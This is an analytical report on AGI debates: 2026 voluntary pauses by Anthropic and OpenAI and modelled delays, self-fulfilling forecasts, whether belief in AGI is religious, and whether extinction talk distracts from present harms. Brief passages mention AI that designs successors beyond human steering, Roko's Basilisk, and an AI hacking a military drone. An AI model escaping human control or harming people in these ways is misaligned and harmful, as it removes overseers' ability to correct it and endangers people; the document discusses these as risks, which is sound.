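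Huang and Zuckerberg may judge the danger to be smaller. But Huang sells the chips, and Nvidia could lose orders if the pace slowed. The laboratories, however, might benefit financially from a slower pace. UA.News cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that each new model costs so much more than the last that investors would see a clearer path to profit if the race slowed. If he is right, the companies have more to gain from mutual restraint than people who make the competition argument assume, provided all of them take part.

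By the end of November the proposals had become more specific. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. On the same day, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence and for shared standards, so that progress would not leave "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (Mint, *‘People must remain in control of future’*). According to UA.News, OpenAI did not explain what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

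The US government has been reluctant to slow AI developers down. Trump reacted sceptically to the September appeal. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a market leader is writing rules to protect itself from competitors, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (2026). (AIAIAI.FYI describes Sacks as a White House adviser and UA.News as a former one.) The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while this argument is happening in public and most of the public is wary of the industry. The White House has taken some smaller steps that don't limit how fast companies may go. Amodei notes that its Accord on Super Intelligence favours measures like embedded evaluators, and that the White House has set up a hotline with China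 for reporting AI incidents.

### How long the pauses lasted

Both companies have also held something back on their own.

| Company | What it held back | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months, February to June 2026 | Tech Trenches |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Began in September 2026; no length given | NDTV Profit |
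| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November 2026 to January 2027 | StanislavKrym |
| Anthropic | Use of each new leading model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days per model | Tech Trenches |

OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, so that it has time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, that more than 100 other employees are following them, and that smaller research projects continue. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

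Tech Trenches doubts that any of this matters much. No outsider saw the original start date for the training run or will see the run begin, so Anthropic is the only source for when the pause started and when it ends. Anthropic also kept releasing new models between Amodei's first essay in September and the company's stock market listing in November. Tech Trenches does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

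Even taken at face value, the delays are short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each measure would postpone dangerous capabilities. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone them by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait, if the company kept it up while AI took over AI research, would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and the model's builders aren't sure they can trust it.

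The pauses are still some evidence that the companies are not in a pure prisoner's dilemma, where none would give up a day of its lead unless it expected something in return. Anthropic and OpenAI say they gave up more than a day, before any law required it and without knowing what their rivals would do. They may have gained something in return, since a reputation for caution can attract staff and customers. Amodei openly relies on this. He wants other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices so they can compete for the same people, and calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by staying in the lead to set an example, Anthropic also encourages everyone to race to superintelligence.

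### Delay and prevention

None of this comes close to a decision not to build AGI. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. Only the first bears on whether people *could* stop, and it is the competition argument again. The other two are reasons not to want to. He adds that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, so he thinks one company can choose to stop but doubts that the world can.

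Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If China refused, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing the race. Even he wants only to delay superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

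A delay does little by itself to make AGI less likely in the long run. In the invented example used earlier, researchers have a 3% chance of success each year and there is a 1% chance each year that something stops them permanently, so the probability that AGI eventually arrives is about 75%. A two-year pause lowers that by only a percentage point or two. But if governments used those two years to build an inspection system that raised the yearly chance of a permanent stop to 3%, the probability would fall to about half. The effect of a pause depends mostly on what people do with the time. A pause could even make AGI more likely if two years of safety research made it look much less frightening, because people would then have less reason to stop.

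The pauses of 2026 count against the idea that nobody in this race can slow down, but barely against the claim that AGI will come eventually. Nobody has yet had the chance to refute strong inevitability. A company or country would have to know how to build AGI, expect to gain from it, and choose not to build it, and its rivals would have to do the same for a long time.

People might also lose the chance to choose. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued in November that AI systems which design their successors without human help could outpace people's ability to steer them. If so, people who could refuse AGI this year might be unable to stop what follows it a few years later.

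### Forecasts that help to bring themselves about

A company acts partly on its beliefs about its rivals, so a forecast of AGI can make AGI more likely. Jedlička retells the sociologist Robert Merton's classic example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe that a healthy bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described in the 1990s how something similar happens with new technologies. Someone announces that a technology is possible and will be valuable. Funders and engineers put it on their agendas. Once enough of them do, a company that ignores the promise risks being left behind, so it joins in. By then the promise has become a requirement, and people work on the technology because they expect everyone else to.

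Moore's law is the standard example of a prediction that held for decades partly because many people spent a lot of money to make it hold. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Chipmakers came to treat the forecast as a schedule, because a firm that expected its rivals to double on time had to plan to do the same. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps of what equipment makers would need to supply and when.

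But Moore's law depended on physics as well as belief. As transistors approached the size of a few dozen atoms, progress became slower and more expensive, and the industry gave up its joint roadmap in 2016, though every chipmaker would have liked the old pace to continue. Belief alone can cause a bank run, but AGI is more like Moore's law, because expecting it can't supply any ideas still needed to build it.

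Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI already works this way. He says its promises are set in a future so vague and distant that nobody can check them, so they attract investment for much longer than ordinary hype does. His evidence, statements and documents from people who promote AGI, shows what they promised, but not that the promises caused the spending. The models did improve, and that could have led leaders to forecast AGI and investors to fund it, even if the forecasts didn't influence the investors.

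Better evidence would show whether forecasts or results are driving spending. If a company increased its spending just after a rival announced an early date for AGI, when its own sales and test results had not changed, the forecast would probably be the cause. Board papers that justified a new data centre by a competitor's expected progress would be more direct evidence. Researchers could also compare start-ups with similar products to see whether those that promise AGI raise more money. The most revealing test would come if forecasts moved much later while models kept improving at the same rate. Spending would then fall if forecasts were driving it, and continue if results were. For now the evidence is mainly testimony, such as the employees' statement about competitive pressure, which is good evidence that the pressure exists but doesn't measure how much of it comes from forecasts.

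Forecasts can also help prevent what they predict. Jedlička complains that many AI scenarios assume society will drift towards disaster without resisting. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. The events of 2026 fit this at least a little. Amodei asked for a speed limit because he expects AI may soon be able to build its own successor. If Congress passes one, his forecast will have helped delay what it predicted.

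## The claim that belief in AGI is religious

In April 2024 Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told The New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". He said he didn't believe in AGI because he was a strong atheist. His remark is probably the best-known version of the charge that belief in AGI resembles religious faith and lacks scientific support.

Mensch was 31 and had recently left Google DeepMind's Paris laboratory to compete with OpenAI. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, sets the remark beside Musk's 2024 forecast, made the same week, of AI smarter than any one person. According to DT Next's *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ eyes tech giants in US*, Mensch was uncomfortable with Silicon Valley's "very religious" fascination with AGI and thought American AI companies posed a more imminent threat to cultures around the world.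 He still expected AI to make workers retrain within about two years. He also wanted light regulation in Europe, which, as Hogg points out, may have given him a motive to dismiss the more alarming possibilities.

Since then he has complained less that AGI won't exist and more that the idea is unhelpful. In January 2026 he told a podcast that AGI is largely "a north star" for improving systems over time, and that no single abstraction like it can solve a large company's problems, according to Global Advisors. In June he called AGI a "poor point concept" in an interview with CNBC, according to a summary published with the transcript of *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026). In October he said that AI is still software and that its operators can switch it off, ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports. His company's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample,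 has taken a different view, saying in May that AGI or superintelligence would probably appear very soon and that Europe needed access to it, according to tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*.

Some writers have reversed the meaning of Mensch's 2024 remark. Arc's *The deep spiritual history of AI* lists him among technologists who describe their work as making a god, and quotes "about creating God" but leaves out his disbelief. The Christian Post's *What are tech moguls saying about AI, AGI and 'creating God'* quotes the whole remark and correctly presents him as a dissenter.

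### What "religious" means here

Critics who call belief in AGI religious may be making any of four charges:

- **Shared content:** believers expect salvation, apocalypse or immortality.
- **Shared function:** the belief gives them a community, a mission and a sense of meaning.
- **Descent:** the ideas developed out of religious ones.
- **Disregard for evidence:** believers would hold on to the belief whatever happened.

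The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the classic case that belief in AGI shares content with religion in his 2008 article *Apocalyptic AI*. The article compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, Geraci found people who feel out of place in the present world and expect a perfect new one, where they will live in transformed bodies. An essay from the Social Science Research Council draws on his work and adds that in both kinds of story, upheaval must come before paradise. The journalist Sigal Samuel, quoted in Christianity Today, finds more parallels, including uploaded minds that live forever and an AI that judges what is best with mathematical certainty.

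The comparison with religion even includes a version of hell. In The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein retells "Roko's Basilisk", a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned the topic. The story became famous, but that doesn't show that many people believed it.

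These parallels fit Kurzweil very well but hardly fit many other people. Brockman's AGI, a system with uneven abilities that can manage almost any task people do on a computer, bears little resemblance to heaven. Critics sometimes make the parallels seem closer by redefining the term. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes AGI and superintelligence as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings", which goes far beyond the definitions that researchers use. Loose descriptions also make parallels easy to find. Smallpox vaccination can be made to sound religious because it promised to deliver humanity from a plague, asked everyone to take part, and had bitter unbelievers.

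In *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, an opinion article for The Washington Post, Geoff Shullenberger (2026) focuses more on what the belief does for people. He argues that the technology industry used to be concerned with means and that AI has turned its attention to ultimate ends. His main example is Yudkowsky, who inspired many AI developers before he turned against building superintelligence. As a teenager, Yudkowsky called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life", so he saw it as a goal in itself rather than a means to another.

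The sociologist Carolyn Chen provides firmer evidence because she studied Silicon Valley's workers rather than relying on its prophets. In her book *Work Pray Code*, she argues that religious needs there have moved into the workplace rather than disappeared. Christianity Today reports that some of the people she studied had been very devout but drifted away from their faith after they started working in the area. But her subjects were skilled technology workers in general, so nothing about AGI in particular follows from her research. If any absorbing job can take over some of the functions of a church, then working on AGI can, but so can working on other kinds of software.

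According to a summary quoted in The New Atlantis, the historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that the modern faith in technology began in a strain of Christianity that saw invention as a way to reverse the effects of the Fall, when Adam and Eve lost paradise.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres propose a more recent family tree. In a 2024 paper they gave the name TESCREAL to seven overlapping movements:

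| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to improve the human body and mind |
| Extropianism | Overcome limits such as ageing and death (an optimistic branch of transhumanism) |
| Singularitarianism | Prepare for, or bring about, the moment when superintelligence transforms the world |
| Cosmism | Spread intelligence through space and merge with machines |
| Rationalism | Learn to reason better (the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky) |
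| Effective altruism | Use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Treat improving the distant future as a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle mainly to twentieth-century eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children, so their paper is only partly about religion. They are right that these movements influenced the field. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) quotes Altman saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Goertzel also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. However, the label covers both Altman, who is building the most powerful systems he can, and Yudkowsky, who wants everyone to stop, so one can't infer much about a person's beliefs from it.

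In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, published in a Catholic magazine, Sammons (2026) uses the same acronym and calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism". His objection is nearly the opposite of Mensch's. An atheist who compares AGI to God means that both are fantasies, while a Catholic means that AGI is a poor imitation of a real God. Calling a belief "religious" is therefore a criticism only when combined with a further view about religion.

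Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that predictions of godlike AI, uploaded minds and cities in space lack evidence and rest on bad science. He thinks technology billionaires find them convincing because they make endless growth seem noble and offer an escape from death. Maréchal similarly complains that public debate treats some of these believers' conclusions as settled fact, such as the idea that AI is the most transformative technology of all time and that people can only adapt to it. Becker's argument is much stronger against mind uploading than against AI, because nobody has uploaded any part of a human mind, while AI models have improved quickly on tests that outsiders can run.

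### The chants and the AI church

The most popular anecdotes are about Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that he had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at the company's 2022 holiday party. He also commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI that did not share human aims and set it on fire at a gathering of the company's leaders.

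Sutskever's views matter because he ran research at the company that launched ChatGPT. But a chant at an office party is weak evidence of what the people chanting believed, because sales teams also chant, usually without any religious meaning.

Altman also likened founding a technology company to founding a religion, and RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) cites the comparison. He made it in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, in a blog post about successful founders in general. RAND's better example comes from Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which an OpenAI researcher says some developers believe AGI will cause a rapture, and insists on the word "literally". If that is accurate, a few people at the company held something like a religious belief, but this is one researcher's description of other people's beliefs, with no indication of how many held them.

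Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, went further and founded a church. According to Lynn's *They Are Building a Church for an AI God*, he set up Way of the Future in 2015 for the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", and the US tax authority granted it an exemption. Lynn argues that a legal filing can't be dismissed as metaphor the way other people's religious language can.

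She is right that Levandowski went beyond metaphor, but the filing shows only what one man did. He was prominent in self-driving cars but did not run a laboratory trying to build AGI. The church held no regular services. He closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its money, about $175,000, to a civil rights organisation, then announced in 2023 that he was reviving it. The church is the only example of its kind that critics regularly cite, which suggests that very few people in the industry want to worship an AI, or at least to register a church for that purpose.

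Surveys give a better picture of the field than anecdotes. The researchers surveyed disagreed so widely about how and when AGI might be achieved that they don't seem to share a faith. But the leading companies employ only a small fraction of AI researchers, so a shared faith could exist within them without showing up in a broad survey.

### Mensch's inference

Set out in steps, Mensch's remark becomes a short argument:

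1. AGI would be a God that people create.
2. There is no God.
3. So there will be no AGI.

The word "God" changes meaning between the first two steps. An atheist denies that a supernatural being exists, which has no bearing on what engineers can build. Some early inventors of flying machines may have dreamed of flying like angels, but that gave atheists no reason to doubt the aeroplane.

The first step is also false on most definitions. A machine that met Morris and colleagues' standard for Competent AGI would be more like a decent co-worker than a god. Mensch's comparison fits talk of superintelligence better, but even a superintelligence could make mistakes, run short of electricity, and fail to predict the weather a year ahead.

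Mensch was talking to a reporter and may have only been making a quip. More charitably, he may have meant that people believe in AGI out of hope, as others believe in God, and that he doesn't share beliefs formed that way. This is a better argument, because he would be accusing believers of ignoring evidence. But it gives him a reason not to rely on their confidence, but not a reason to think they are wrong.

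### Where a belief comes from

Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, an atheist, disliked the theory partly because it sounded like the Book of Genesis. Critics could easily have called what became the Big Bang theory religious, since it included a moment of creation and a priest had proposed it. In the 1960s astronomers detected the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and most of them accepted the theory.

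Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Even if everything Noble writes about medieval monks is correct, AGI could still arrive in 2030. Likewise, a comforting belief can be true. A treatment may work even though the patient believes in it because she desperately wants it to.

The origin of a belief does matter when other people treat the belief itself as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within ten years, and then learns that a well-known researcher is confident it will come. If such researchers would be confident 80% of the time when AGI really was that close, and only 20% of the time when it wasn't, the reader should raise her estimate to about 63%:

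0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

Now suppose that a longing for salvation makes researchers confident 80% of the time in both cases. Their confidence is then no evidence either way, and she should stay at 30% rather than drop to zero. So even a completely successful religious critique would remove only one reason for expecting AGI. It would not weaken the evidence from benchmarks, time horizons and METR's findings. Shared content, shared function and descent are relevant only as hints that believers might have stopped paying attention to evidence.

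Sceptics also have comforting beliefs with religious origins. The first objection to thinking machines that Alan Turing considered in 1950 was that God gives immortal souls to people and not to machines. The second was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Hoping that people will remain special doesn't make a modern sceptic wrong either.

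### What would change their minds

The standard picture of belief that ignores evidence comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They described a small group that expected a flood to destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954, and reported that when no flood came, the most committed members tried harder to win converts. Later archival research has cast doubt on this account. If belief in AGI fits the picture, we would expect believers to explain away failures and name no result that could count against their belief.

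Some people who predict AGI do behave a little like religious believers. Musk's 2024 forecast failed, and by January 2026 he was predicting much the same thing for the end of that year. Altman is the only judge of whether his own latest forecast comes true.

Vinge said in advance what would count as evidence against the Singularity. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates later as well as earlier, and believers who only wanted the end to be near would have had no reason to move them later.

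A critic could reply that these forecasters have only changed the date and have never questioned whether AGI is coming. That is mostly true, but they have not had much reason to question it, given the evidence of the last few years. Nobody can know how many believers would give up until models barely improve over several years of heavy spending.

The sceptics have had a harder test, because the surprises have mostly gone against them.

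LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explained something so obvious. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun kept his general view that text is not enough. He may be right, since answering one question correctly doesn't show a full understanding of the physical world, but he had chosen the example himself, and its failure seems to have changed his theory very little.

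Chollet responded more like someone following the evidence. In December 2024, when an OpenAI model called o3 did well on his first ARC test, he wrote that it could adapt to tasks that were new to it, an ability he had long said language models lacked. He also said he would be convinced that AGI had arrived when nobody could invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He later shortened his estimate of how long AGI would take.

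Marcus has also committed in advance to terms that others can hold him to. When he proposed his five tests in 2022, he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not pass three or more of them by 2029.

If Mensch rejects AGI because he is an atheist, his own view fails this test, since no benchmark score or other evidence could change his mind. His later complaint that AGI is a poor guide for a company with complicated problems is easier to test, because one could compare companies that organise their work around AGI with companies that don't.

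So the charge is fair against particular people on both sides, but not against belief in AGI as such. A reader can test whether it fits someone who makes a confident claim by asking what result would prove the claim wrong and when that result is due.

### The reply of the accused

Avital Balwit, who works at Anthropic, answers the critics in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, published in The Free Press. She agrees that AI researchers at parties in the San Francisco area joke about "building God", but says that "no one I have met means it literally". She explains the joke as shorthand for how powerful later systems might become once they start improving themselves. She describes her colleagues as mostly lapsed believers or lifelong unbelievers who think that the world consists of atoms and physical laws. In her view, their work happens to bring them close to old questions about what people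 are and what comes after them, but they are not trying to fill a gap left by religion.

Balwit is in a good position to know what her colleagues mean by a joke, but she also has an interest in making them sound sensible, and people don't always know why an idea attracts them. Jeremy Nixon, a co-founder of AGI House, a shared house in San Francisco where many AI researchers have met, gives a slightly different account. In a New York Times article that New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) quotes, he says he has met a generation of scientists who shunned traditional religion in favour of technology. The two accounts are compatible, since a person can give up religion and care intensely about AI without thinking of AI as a replacement for religion.

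Balwit also concedes that the power her colleagues have in mind is "functionally omniscient or omnipotent". This prediction about machines involves nothing supernatural, but it is enormous, and showing that the people who make it are sane and secular does not support it.

Other people at Anthropic have made the religious critique. Christianity Today quotes the company's co-founder Jack Clark as wondering whether much of the "breathless enthusiasm for AGI" comes from "misplaced religious impulses". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called it dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. Both men still expect extremely powerful AI within a few years. They evidently think a person can reject religious enthusiasm for AGI and still accept the forecast, and they are right about that, whether or not the forecast is correct.

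## The claim that talk of AGI distracts from present problems

The distraction critique holds that attention to AGI displaces attention or resources from more useful or more urgent matters. Even a true belief can take up too much of people's time, so critics who make this argument don't have to show that AGI is impossible or that people believe in it for religious reasons. They do have to show that something better gets less attention or fewer resources as a result.

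### What counts as a distraction

Talk of AGI is a distraction if it takes attention or money that would otherwise have gone to something better. Proving this requires evidence of that trade-off, not just evidence that people talk about AGI a great deal.

Suppose a parliamentary committee held ten hearings on AI last year, all about present harms such as biased hiring software. This year it holds twenty, eight of them about AGI. If it would have held twenty hearings on present harms anyway, AGI has displaced eight of them. But if alarm about AGI led the members to add all ten extra hearings, present harms get two more hearings than they would have without it. The schedule is the same in both cases, so a critic who says that talk of AGI distracts from present harms needs evidence of what the committee would otherwise have done.

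*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay that Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, argues that public debate settles on a few topics at a time because people and institutions have finite attention and tend to copy each other's choice of what to attend to. Worry about AGI would then have to displace some other topic, but that could be tax reform or football instead of biased software. The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* argues instead that one worry about AI usually strengthens the others. For example, a reader who becomes alarmed about superintelligence may start reading about AI and jobs as well.

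Whether the displaced topic deserved the attention more depends on how dangerous AI is. The Noema essay calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, and on that view almost any present harm deserves more attention. Prospect reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. Someone who agreed with him would hardly call the subject a distraction, even if it took up every one of the committee's hearings. Much of the argument about distraction is therefore an argument about risk, which counting hearings can't settle.

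### The public, governments and companies

Critics disagree about who is being distracted. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are mainly concerned with the public. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that the idea of AGI encourages people to think a program good at predicting words can also fill gaps in social services or solve climate change. It advises anyone who hears a speaker promise or threaten AGI to ask which social or political problems the speaker is "papering over". The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". A goal that is enormous and vague can outweigh any present harm, because nobody can say how much the goal is worth.

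Both cite Eric Schmidt's remarks on the climate. He dismissed concern about AI's emissions, arguing that people are not organised well enough to solve climate change, so the best hope is to build more data centres and let AGI solve it. This is a clear case of someone using AGI to excuse a present harm, but it is one man's argument, and it doesn't show that anyone did less to cut emissions because of it.

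Critics often have specific present harms in mind. Zuckerman (2026), in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)*, describes research that Katherine Maher, head of the American broadcaster NPR, presented at a conference in October. When public broadcasters tested commercial AI systems with questions about the news, 45% of the answers had significant problems, and 20% contained outdated information or a seriously wrong, made-up detail. News organisations' advertising revenue has fallen by 80% in twenty years, and AI summaries threaten to reduce it further because people read the summary instead of visiting the newspaper's website.

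At the same conference, Marcus suggested that people think less about "P(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, and more about "P(dystopia)". He is particularly worried that governments will use AI surveillance to stay in power. Zuckerman found this easier to picture than extinction. He was struck that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September set off a wide debate about AI killing everyone, had trouble describing how it might happen when a journalist asked him. Coxon eventually gave the example of an AI that hacks into a military drone. It is fair to ask for a concrete scenario, but a danger that is easy to describe is not necessarily more likely. For example, "I will be late tomorrow because of a burst tyre" is easier to picture than "I will be late tomorrow", but it is less probable.

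Other critics think that talk of AGI misdirects governments. In August 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI a distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords had earlier found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and, without ruling out catastrophe, said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation and other immediate problems. AlgorithmWatch, which monitors the use of automated systems, says that it takes long-term risks seriously but that AGI gets outsized attention while existing models already need urgent governance. Prospect reports that Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, fears that politicians who write rules for a "future fantasy" will give up on governing present technology.

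These critics disagree about what governments should do instead. Krishnan served an administration that wanted to free AI companies from regulation. The AI Now Institute objects that the race for AGI gives governments an excuse not to regulate, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations used public money and executive power to push American companies ahead.

The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. The programme was supposed to produce general advances in AI, but it did not meet its own goals. This shows that a government can waste money on a grand vision of AI. It is less clear whether the money would otherwise have gone to something better, because one of the programme's main purposes was military and the alternative might have been another weapon.

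In August 2025, Schmidt and Selina Xu, a researcher who works with him, called in The New York Times for Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. They contrasted Silicon Valley with China, which was concentrating on putting AI to work. In this version of the distraction claim, the problem is that companies fail to build useful products, such as hospital scheduling systems or factory robots, not that they neglect bias or surveillance.

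It is also the hardest version to test, because much of the work serves both purposes. A model that OpenAI trains as a step towards AGI is also the product it sells to hospitals. Prospect says that AI's real successes have come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, the protein program that won Hassabis his Nobel Prize. But AlphaFold2 came from DeepMind, so the pursuit of AGI evidently left room for at least one extremely useful tool. A better test would look at how companies divide their engineers and chips between long-range projects and products for customers. (The effect of AGI on the aims of research is a separate question.)

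### Mensch on warnings of extreme risk

Critics usually describe the distraction as a side effect. In February 2026 Mensch said that it was deliberate.

At that month's AI summit in India, Altman gave his two-year estimate for superintelligence and suggested an international body for AI like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. Amodei had recently published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay that warned of AI helping to create biological weapons. When Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Mensch about such warnings on 20 February, he replied that they were "mostly distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He called the extreme risks "science fiction" and said the speeches about them were "very deliberately crafted" diversions. He thought the real danger in the near future was AI's influence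 on how people think and vote, and added that the people talking about extreme risks owned the tools that could exert this influence.

Mensch made a claim about motives, which is stronger than saying that the warnings draw attention away from elections. Evidence for it could be, for example, an internal message in which a company planned to answer questions about election influence by talking about superintelligence. Mensch pointed only to an incentive, and companies also have an incentive not to frighten people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tactic would be risky, because alarmed politicians are likely to regulate companies more.

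He had an answer to this by October. ABC Color reports him as saying that some large companies may benefit from emphasising the risks if that reduces competition. This is plausible because a big company can afford lawyers and safety inspectors more easily than a small one. He also runs a smaller competitor, so one would expect him to say it. In the same interview he said the main risk was that two or three companies would control a technology that could produce much of the world's economic growth. He argued that Europe should build its own models, which is Mistral's business.

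Mensch's company also takes superintelligence more seriously than the phrase "science fiction" suggests. In May, tportal described him as convinced that Europe had to develop general AI and superintelligence for its security. He could consistently believe that superintelligence is coming and that its dangers are imaginary, but he would need to explain why a machine far more capable than people would be safe, and calling the danger science fiction doesn't explain it.

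### Whether reading about extinction lowers other concerns

The best test of the distraction claim so far, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), studied the public. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, then ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited participants through Prolific, a research recruitment website, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

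- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States.
- Study 2, in May 2024, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from the United Kingdom.
- Study 3, in June 2024, had 4,800 from the United States.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

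Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the studies, the three main measures were whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings, in points on the scale. The distraction hypothesis predicts negative numbers in the rows about immediate risks.

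| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
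| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all of them were false, about three would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so the adjusted p-value accounts for the number of tests.

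Reading headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. On most measures, it did not make them less worried about immediate harms, and in Study 1 it made them slightly more worried. In Study 3, every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

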